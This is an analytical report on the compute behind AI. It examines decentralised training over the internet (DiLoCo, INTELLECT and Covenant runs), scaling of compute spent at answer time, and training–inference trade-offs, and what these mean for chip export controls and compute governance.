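Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. With 32-bit numbers, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would need about eight days for each exchange, counting both sending and receiving. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3's training took 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Limiting each exchange to ten minutes would limit the model to 600 million weights.

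Professional connections are faster but still far too slow. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report that machines within a cluster are linked at up to 3.2 terabits per second, while the links between their own distant sites ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, roughly a thousand times slower.

### DiLoCo step by step

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. It lets copies of a model diverge during training and synchronizes them only occasionally.

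1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, called inner steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference, called the outer gradient, contains everything the site has learned in that round.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights. It also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds (momentum), which gave much better models than simply averaging the weights.
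6. The result becomes the starting point for the next round.

With 500 inner steps, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, and Epoch AI describes the resulting drop in performance as small. The method still needs fairly fast links for very large models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the training of Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. To spend half its time computing, ordinary training needed 126 gigabits per second between sites, but 2 gigabits per second was enough with an exchange every 100 steps.

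Compression reduces the traffic further. Quantisation rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits, and sparsification sends only the largest numbers. Many methods add error feedback, in which each site stores what it left out and adds it to its next update. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested rounding alone in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Cutting outer gradients from 16 bits per number to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%.

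A third improvement, Streaming DiLoCo (2025), divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while the chips keep training. Total traffic stays the same, but its peak falls and the chips rarely wait. The drawback is that each site receives the averaged update a few steps late.

### What more sites cost

Averaging works less well as the number of sites grows. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the outer gradients of different sites are almost perpendicular. The average of *M* perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√*M* as long as each of them, so with 16 sites the shared model moves only about a quarter as far as any single site did. The researchers got better models by averaging the lengths and directions separately.

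Charles and colleagues at Google measured the drawbacks systematically. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four or eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. For each combination they searched for the best learning rate and batch size. They then used the results to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights and trained those with up to four copies. They calculated the delays from slow networks instead of measuring them, so the study tests the learning method but not the network links.

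The table shows the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and how much DiLoCo changed the loss.

| Weights | Loss with ordinary training | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
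| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Training with more copies makes the final model worse, but the loss in quality is smaller for larger models. With two copies, the largest models turned out slightly better than they did with ordinary training.

Even a 1% penalty matters because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the study's fit, loss is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.095. Compute grows with the square of the number of weights, because Charles and colleagues also gave larger models proportionally more text. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 3%. The penalty for eight copies is thus equivalent to dividing compute by 2.2 at 35 million weights and by 1.25 at 2.4 billion. For four copies at 10 billion weights, it is equivalent to dividing compute by only about 1.06.

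Epoch AI summarises the same data by saying that going from one node to eight costs about 1.5 times the compute. It then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of about six. A simple power law reproduces that figure:

compute penalty ≈ (number of nodes)^0.195

The exponent gives a penalty of 1.5 at eight nodes and 6.0 at 10,000. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and the evidence for it is thin. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight copies, and at most four for their largest models. Google's later tests reached 16 sites, and the largest internet run to date merged updates from 20. The true penalty at 10,000 nodes could be lower or higher than 6.0. Penalties shrink as models grow, and the models that matter here are far larger than 10 billion weights. But the average of 10,000 perpendicular updates would be a hundred times shorter than each one, and nobody has shown that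 any correction works at that scale.

### Two runs over the internet

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, tested the method outside the laboratory with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that it trained on a trillion tokens. Thirty independent contributors supplied up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s, in five countries on three continents. Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and the machines then took between one and seven minutes to exchange updates. Exchanging only every 100 steps and rounding the updates to 8 bits, which made them four times smaller, cut total traffic 400-fold. The chips spent 83% of the time computing when the machines were spread across the world and 96% when all were in the United States.

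The run showed that the engineering worked, but the model was weak. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 41.7% for Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Meta had trained its smaller model on twice as much text, so the total compute was similar.

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues trained, is seven times as large. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, a Blackwell-generation chip, could join. Software scored each site's update by testing whether it improved the model's predictions on sample text, and each round used up to 20 of the best updates. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round. The team had to stretch its training schedule because fewer sites took part than planned.

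Each site sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction, and the sites exchanged updates only every 30 steps. Error feedback may explain why 2 bits were enough here when they ruined the models in Google's tests. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

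That figure is doubtful as evidence about ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second. Even compressed, an update to 72 billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes, and each site downloads the updates of up to 19 others. Downloading 19 updates at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, so the chips would compute for at most two-thirds of the time. Seventy seconds would roughly fit a limit of 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is available to data centres but not to most homes.

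The model is respectable for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and 65.5% for LLM360's K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained on a single cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the three models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this run matched a model that was nearly three years old.

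### Reinforcement learning with volunteers

Reinforcement learning suits distant sites much better, because most of the work is generating attempts at a task, and the machines doing this don't need to communicate with each other. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model of the same name this way, starting from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines downloaded the current model, attempted mathematics and programming problems and sent back their answers. A central cluster that the company trusted then adjusted the weights and sent out the new version.

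Each new version of the model was 62 gigabytes and took about 14 minutes to reach all the volunteers. The volunteers kept answering with a version two steps old, so they did not have to wait for the transfer. In a preliminary test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, even versions four steps old did not slow learning. The volunteers did about four times as much computing as the central cluster.

Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier training with the same method. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much volunteers could improve a model, but it does show that the work can be divided so that slower chips, including consumer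 models, contribute. This supports the idea of generating attempts on memory-rich chips and updating the weights on fast ones. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Separate regions and mixed chips

In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one at each exchange. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues presented in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each site, or "learner", trains continuously. A central program on ordinary processors collects weight fragments from the learners that are ready, merges them and sends the result back. It counts fragments more heavily from learners that have processed more text since their last update, and it waits briefly before each merge so that slightly late learners can join.

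Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners spread across the Midwest, South, West and Great Plains of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data centre. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though they call this comparison somewhat contrived because anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The experiment still shows that an owner can join clusters in distant regions without building a special network between them.

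For a restricted developer, the mixed-hardware experiment matters more. Four learners used Google's TPU v5p chips and four used another type, listed in the paper as v5e in one place and v6e in another. The experiment tested two generations only if the second type was v6e, since v5e and v5p are variants of the same generation. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of random variation. It then trained a model with 2 billion weights in three ways.

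| Rule for merging | Share of time the chips did useful work | Average score on text tests | Average score on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one learner is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge when one is ready, after a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the grace period, the mixed cluster lost neither time nor quality, but the speed gap was only 18%. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, and results were less encouraging in an experiment with gaps of that size. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small language model on five workers that took 0.74 to 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest worker supplied 58% of all updates. The two slowest together supplied 12%, and the shared model had typically changed 14 to 17 times by the time their updates arrived. Correcting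 the outdated parts of each update improved the final loss from 7.89 to 7.35, but correction cannot make a slow worker supply more updates. A developer can avoid the problem by giving a site with slow chips more of them, so that all sites keep the same pace. Google's team also adjusted the number of chips per learner to allow for differences in memory.

Decoupled training also limits the damage from breakdowns, since a failed chip stops only its own learner. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Ordinary training that could continue with the remaining chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight learners and 93% for 16, though scores on the image tests were a little lower with 16 learners than with eight. Large systems of older chips have more to gain from limiting the damage in this way.

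The team also tested adding spare machines in the middle of a run. The run started with four learners, used 16 for half of the total computing, and finished in 62% of the time at the same quality. The total computing did not change, so this saves time but not chip-hours.

### How much compute volunteers could gather

The internet runs used far less compute than those of leading developers. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4, a leading model from the American company xAI.

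Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will be the limit. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it calculates that sending only a quarter of the values, rounded to 4 bits, would allow a model eight times as large, which developers would normally train with 64 times the compute. Communicating while computing would allow the model to double in size again, with four times the compute. Together these steps would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations over the same links, though nobody has tested the full combination at that scale.

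Finding enough machines is harder. By Epoch AI's count, the compute of decentralised training projects has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI uses three comparisons to judge whether the growth can last:

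- **The world's stock of AI chips.** Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips added up to about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centre held about 300,000, less than 2%. Much of the rest may stand idle at times, but a volunteer project could reach only a fraction of it.
- **Folding@home.** This volunteer project simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3.
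- **Bitcoin.** The machines behind the currency are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

The Bitcoin comparison is only about money, since Bitcoin mining machines cannot train models. Miners also earn income from their machines, and a training network would have to pay its contributors in some similar way. Covenant-72B already pays contributors through a blockchain, but participation still fell short of the planned level.

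From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but will not reach the frontier this decade. Even with equal compute, they would lag because low-communication methods reduce quality. Covenant-72B, which appeared three months later, supports this view. It used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, released 15 months earlier, so compute grew about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, but they do not suggest 20-fold annual growth.

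The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues give imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶, or roughly 1/4,000 the speed of a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's figure may reflect the chips' peak speed.

DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research, another start-up, splits the model between machines, so that each holds only some of the layers. The machines must constantly exchange intermediate results, but as models get larger, this traffic grows more slowly than the computation. Pluralis compressed the traffic up to 100-fold and trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on volunteers' machines. This method lets chips with little memory take part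 in training, though so far only for small models.

### More chips, or more usable chips

Spreading a training run over several sites uses less of the chips' speed and makes the algorithm less efficient, so a developer needs more chips or more time. A run that would need 10,000 H100s at one site needs about 16,000 across eight sites, given the penalty of 1.5 and chips that compute 95% as much of the time. With four sites and the much smaller penalty that Charles and colleagues found at 10 billion weights, it needs about 11,000. At Epoch AI's extrapolated penalty for 10,000 nodes, it would need more than 60,000.

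The extra chips that distant sites contribute also come from leading-edge factories. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s and Covenant-72B on B200s, both made by TSMC. A network of volunteers can only collect chips that already exist, and most of their owners have other uses for them.

Distributed training lets more of an existing stock of chips work on one model. If a developer has eight equal clusters in different cities, training across all of them instead of one gives its largest run eight times the chips and, after the penalties, about five times the effective compute. That is a large gain for a developer that cannot buy a bigger cluster, and it lets the developer reach some fixed capabilities sooner. A leading developer can use the same method to combine even larger sites, so the gain does little to close the gap to the frontier. Distributed training also doesn't help serve a model to millions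 of users, because that doesn't require the sites to work together.

Pooling older chips has a similar effect. Chips that are too few or too slow to form a competitive cluster can still contribute to a training run elsewhere, so a stock built up over several years stays useful for longer. Epoch AI cites reusing older hardware as one reason Google DeepMind and Meta study these methods. The older chips' slower computation limits the gain, and software may limit it further. None of the large pre-training runs combined chips from different makers, so there is no evidence yet that a Chinese developer could train one model on its Nvidia and Huawei chips together.

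The greater challenge is detecting distributed training. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed methods could allow frontier-scale training outside the large facilities that many proposed rules assume.

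## Measurements of compute spent at answer time

A developer that cannot train a bigger model can use more compute on each problem with the model it has. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the compute used, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before. Whether the extra compute helps an actor without leading-edge chips depends on how much training compute it can replace and how many problems the actor wants to solve.

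### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to spend more compute at answer time is to write a longer answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its result, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. This lets it split a problem into parts, notice a mistake and change its approach. OpenAI released the first widely known model of this kind, o1, in late 2024. *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (冀, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites an Epoch AI finding that reasoning models write about eight times as many tokens per answer as ordinary ones.

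A model can also attempt the same problem many times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random, so the user needs a way to choose among them. Majority voting takes the most common answer, and best-of-N takes the attempt that a second program or model scores highest. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call making many attempts parallel scaling, as opposed to the sequential scaling of a longer chain of thought.

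The benefit of repeated attempts follows from a short formula. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 27 tries. The gain is smaller when the 10% is an average over problems of varying difficulty. If the model has a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 10%, but 27 tries solve almost every problem in the first half and none in the second, for a total of about 50%, and further tries add almost nothing.

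The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Automatic tests can do this for computer programs, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. Most other work needs a judge, often another language model, and judges make mistakes. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this with a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks among *k* samples. The error keeps falling as *k* grows if the judge is accurate, but with a poor judge it falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge rates above the correct ones. They also found an optimal number of samples when testing two small language models on school mathematics problems. In their mathematical model, the advantage of extra inference shrinks as tasks get harder.

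Search combines both approaches. The system extends several partial solutions, checks them along the way and spends its remaining compute on the promising ones. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure calls that network thousands of times to look ahead. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) reports AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

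### Why reinforcement learning made longer reasoning pay

Until 2024, extra inference was seldom worthwhile for language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that early models wrote weak answers, so compute was more useful for training a better model than for generating many poor attempts. The models also handled long texts badly, which made long chains of reasoning unreliable, and users expected immediate replies.

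Reinforcement learning changed this by rewarding whole chains of thought that end in a correct answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the main gain as the ability to use longer outputs productively. Harder tasks often need more steps, and reinforcement learning does not seem to fit more steps into each token. A developer that improves its model this way must therefore use more inference compute on each task to get the benefit.

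How much reinforcement learning improves a model for the compute it uses is disputed. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against reinforcement learning compute and one against inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The web version, *How well does RL scale*, adds a check from OpenAI's later model o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

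Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope, and Epoch AI cites smaller experiments in which one method gained accuracy more than twice as fast as another. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference.

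### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, before reasoning models appeared, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far developers could trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results in powers of ten, and the table converts these to ordinary factors.

| Method | Largest saving | Cost of that saving |
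|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 5 times less inference | 16 times more training |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | about 10 times less inference | about 10 times more training |
| Tree search in game-playing programs | 40 times less training | 40 times more inference |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10 times less training | 28 times more inference |
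| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times less training | 1,000,000 times more inference |

Their rule of thumb was that each method saves about a factor of ten in compute at either training or answer time, in exchange for somewhat more than a factor of ten at the other. They had no figures for chains of thought. The range is far wider for problems whose answers take little compute to check, because a system can generate a huge number of attempts and automatically discard the failures.

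Epoch AI uses these exchange rates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and increasing either tenfold cuts the amount needed of the other tenfold. If it uses 10 units for training instead, it can give users the same quality with 10 units of inference, and its total falls from 101 to 20. More generally, if cutting training compute by *b* powers of ten requires raising inference compute by *a* powers of ten, total compute is lowest when training's share is a/(a + b). Commercial developers should therefore spend similar amounts on both.

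Conversely, an actor with few tasks can save compute by training a weaker model and letting it work longer on each task. If the actor spent 100 units on training and 1 on inference, it could cut its total to 20 by spending 10 on each. Limits on chips therefore constrain an actor with a handful of valuable problems much less than one with many customers.

### Small models, more training text, many samples

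Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates took the methods one at a time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what kind of model a developer should train if it knows that it will sample many answers to each question. Their "Train-to-Test" scaling laws use three quantities:

- *N* is the number of weights in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens in its training text.
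- *k* is the number of attempts at each question.

Each token takes about two operations per weight in inference and six in training, so the two costs are

training compute = 6 × N × D

sampling compute per token of answer = 2 × N × k

The developer has a fixed budget for each. A model with half as many weights can therefore train on twice as much text and make twice as many attempts, but it has less capacity to store what it learns. Roberts and colleagues model this balance as

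loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

*E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the other three terms shrink as the model, the training text and the number of attempts grow. Roberts and colleagues fitted the remaining constants to experiments. Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, which covers only training compute and leads to the common rule of about 20 training tokens per weight. Roberts and colleagues also built a version that predicts pass@k directly and accounts for some questions being harder than others.

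They fitted both versions to 85 existing models and then trained 21 new ones on far more text per weight. The models had between 5 million and 901 million weights. The loss version's predictions for the new models were off by 2.8% and the accuracy version's by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. The recommended model size was much smaller under both versions than under the Chinchilla law.

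The table compares the best of the new models with the best choice under the Chinchilla law on five of the eight tasks. Every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations and the same sampling budget.

| Task | Small model, more text | Chinchilla choice |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million weights) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
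| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

Under the budgets for LAMBADA, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per weight, and made 27 attempts at each question. The larger model trained on about 9 billion tokens, or 21 per weight, and made two attempts. On three of the tasks, the smaller models kept their advantage after further training, although it narrowed in some cases. On SciQ, a model with 84 million weights scored 66.8%, while one with 347 million scored 57.6%.

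These results are an uncertain guide to commercial models. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it assumes a perfect checker that uses no compute. The formula for compute at answer time leaves out the arithmetic on earlier text, which grows with the length of a chain of thought. The forecasts extend to 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times the compute of the largest models in the experiment. Roberts and colleagues plan tests at larger scales.

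Commercial developers had already moved in the same direction to make each answer cheaper. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per weight. Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights was trained on 8 trillion, or 889 per weight. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that model size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation has been falling by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. For mixture-of-experts models, size counts only the weights active for each token.

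Models can be shrunk only so far. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the smallest workable model is about 30% of the recommended size, and research suggesting that very small models never learn rare, complex skills, however much text they are trained on. Smaller models suit a restricted developer that has to serve many users with few chips, but they need more training compute than a Chinchilla-sized model to answer equally well in a single attempt.

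### What public test results show about large models

Ruiloba Portilla also measured the exchange rate for large models, using published test runs from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The analysis grouped models by training compute, divided their runs into bands by number of output tokens, and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. These appear to be totals for a whole run of the test. If each run covered the 198 questions once, the models with more training used about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,100.

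Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference, close to the factor of 28 that Villalobos and Atkinson found for many attempts with expensive checking. But the two token counts differ only by a factor of 14. Counting tokens also overstates the extra compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as it does under the Chinchilla scaling law, the weaker model has about a third as many weights. Using 14 to 25 times as many tokens then takes about 5 to 8 times as many operations.

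The comparison also pools models of different ages, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from better training methods rather than more compute. The training figures for most closed models are estimates, and the tests lean towards science and mathematics. Ruiloba Portilla names scarce data as the main limitation, since few runs remain once the analysis splits them by training compute, tokens and release date.

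OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. Training the larger model took nine times as much compute. It has 117 billion weights to the smaller model's 21 billion, but both are mixture-of-experts models and use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion per token, respectively. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. But on tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks for simulated customers, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

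Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of long reasoning on hard problems, while smaller ones benefit on easier problems they can nearly solve. The evidence is slight, because each rate of gain comes from only two runs, one at low and one at high reasoning effort. If the pattern holds, extra inference replaces training least well on the hardest tasks, where a restricted actor would most want to use it as a substitute.

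Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before levelling off. There was no consistent trend in how quickly scores rose with additional tokens. Part of the levelling-off may reflect the tests themselves, since no model can score above 100%. The curves also connect different models, so they do not show what would happen if one model received more and more compute. The analysis does not cover repeated sampling with a checker, the method with by far the widest range in the 2023 estimates.

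### Ord's fork: inference at deployment or during training

Ord argues that the consequences of inference scaling depend on where developers use the extra compute. They can use it at deployment, each time a user makes a request, or during training, to produce data that a better model learns from.

In the deployment case, if inference per task rises 100-fold, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. The first AI systems to match people at some job might then cost more than the people do. Stolen or freely published weights would also be worth less to most users, because those users would still have to pay for inference. An exception is someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example about biological weapons, since extra inference would bring more models up to the required level.

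Ord also expects export controls and data-centre monitoring to become less effective, because many providers can supply inference from scattered sites. He worries about rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. A user could do this first for a few important tasks, where even a 100,000-fold increase might be affordable.

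Ord's example implies almost the same trade-off between training and inference as Ruiloba Portilla's estimate, under which cutting training compute 1,000-fold would take about 16,000 times more inference. They disagree about how far inference can replace training. Ruiloba Portilla takes the levelling-off as evidence that a given amount of training sets an upper limit on performance. Ord accepts that current methods reach plateaus but notes that companies keep pushing them back, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

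The answer probably differs by task. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training compute can be cut by a factor of 1,000 only for problems whose answers are easy to check, and that this takes a million times more inference, a hundred times Ord's figure. Ruiloba Portilla's data are of little use for such problems, which include programs with automatic tests and formal proofs, because they leave out repeated sampling. For tasks without a good checker, both the plateaus and Halder and Pehlevan's results on judges count against Ord's example.

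In the training case, developers use extra inference to make a model temporarily better and then train a new model to give equally good answers directly. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way:

1. The current network, with the help of search, plays 25,000 games against itself.
2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winners of the games.
3. The improved network, again with search, plays the next set of games.

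After 72 hours of this training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. Researchers call the process iterated distillation and amplification, and Ord thinks a version for language models could speed up progress sharply. But he also notes that the process might level off quickly or need ever larger models, and that as of October 2025 no laboratory had made it work for language models.

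Evidence on this branch is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla finds that smaller models and falling running costs make such training data cheaper to produce, but public data cannot show whether any company is running the full loop. Developers certainly use a single round of it. Epoch AI describes how developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, though models made this way seem more brittle. It also reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million with a newer model in December.

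This branch would help a restricted developer with many users more than the deployment branch would, because the developer would run the extra inference once and each later answer would need less compute. Older chips can do much of the data generation, which is mostly memory-bound and easy to divide between sites, as Prime Intellect did with its volunteers. The total compute may still be large, since the developer has to generate an enormous number of attempts.

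### One hard task and a million users

The number of chips needed for inference depends on how many tokens people want and how fast the chips produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack, runs a model like Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 measured runs, though most used systems much smaller than a full rack.

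The rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Long inputs slow it down because of the memory limit and the extra processing they require. Epoch AI's worldwide totals imply about 120,000 tokens per second with 25,000 tokens of input, and about 10,000 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of input.

If a model makes 10,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each at a hard problem with an automatic checker, it generates a billion tokens. That is a million times as many as in an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens, and about the most that Villalobos and Atkinson thought useful. One rack needs 28 hours to generate them at the slowest of the three speeds and 42 minutes at the fastest.

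The table compares this with what a million people might use in a day. The chat row assumes ten answers of 1,000 tokens per person. The moderate coding row uses Epoch AI's estimate that Meta employees each use a million output tokens a day. The heavy row uses Epoch AI's estimate that some Apple engineers would each use 25 million a day if they spent their $300 daily allowance on Kimi K2.6.

| Use | Output tokens per day | Tokens per second per rack | Racks | Chips |
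|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard problem a day | 1 billion | 10,000 | 1.2 | 83 |
| A million people chatting | 10 billion | 400,000 | 0.3 | 21 |
| A million moderate users of coding agents | 1 trillion | 120,000 | 96 | 6,900 |
| A million heavy users of coding agents | 25 trillion | 120,000 | 2,400 | 174,000 |
| A million people with one hard problem each a day | 1,000 trillion | 10,000 | 1.2 million | 83 million |

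These are averages over a day, and a real service needs spare chips for busy hours. Models larger than Kimi K2.6 would also run more slowly.

Almost any well-funded actor can get access to a single rack. A rack has a total processing performance of about 2.9 million, roughly a quarter of the threshold in the American rule of November 2026, so a Chinese company could rent that much at one site without triggering the rule's requirement. If the actor also has a strong model, such as one with downloadable weights, chip controls will hardly stop it from working on a few valuable problems, though they could have kept it from training the model itself.

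Ordinary chat does not need many chips either. Chip supply becomes a problem when a large population uses the methods that make models more capable. According to 冀, Anthropic found that agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and groups of cooperating agents use about 15 times as many. The heavy coding users in the table would need 174,000 chips. Having models work on one hard problem a day for everyone would take about 24 times as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

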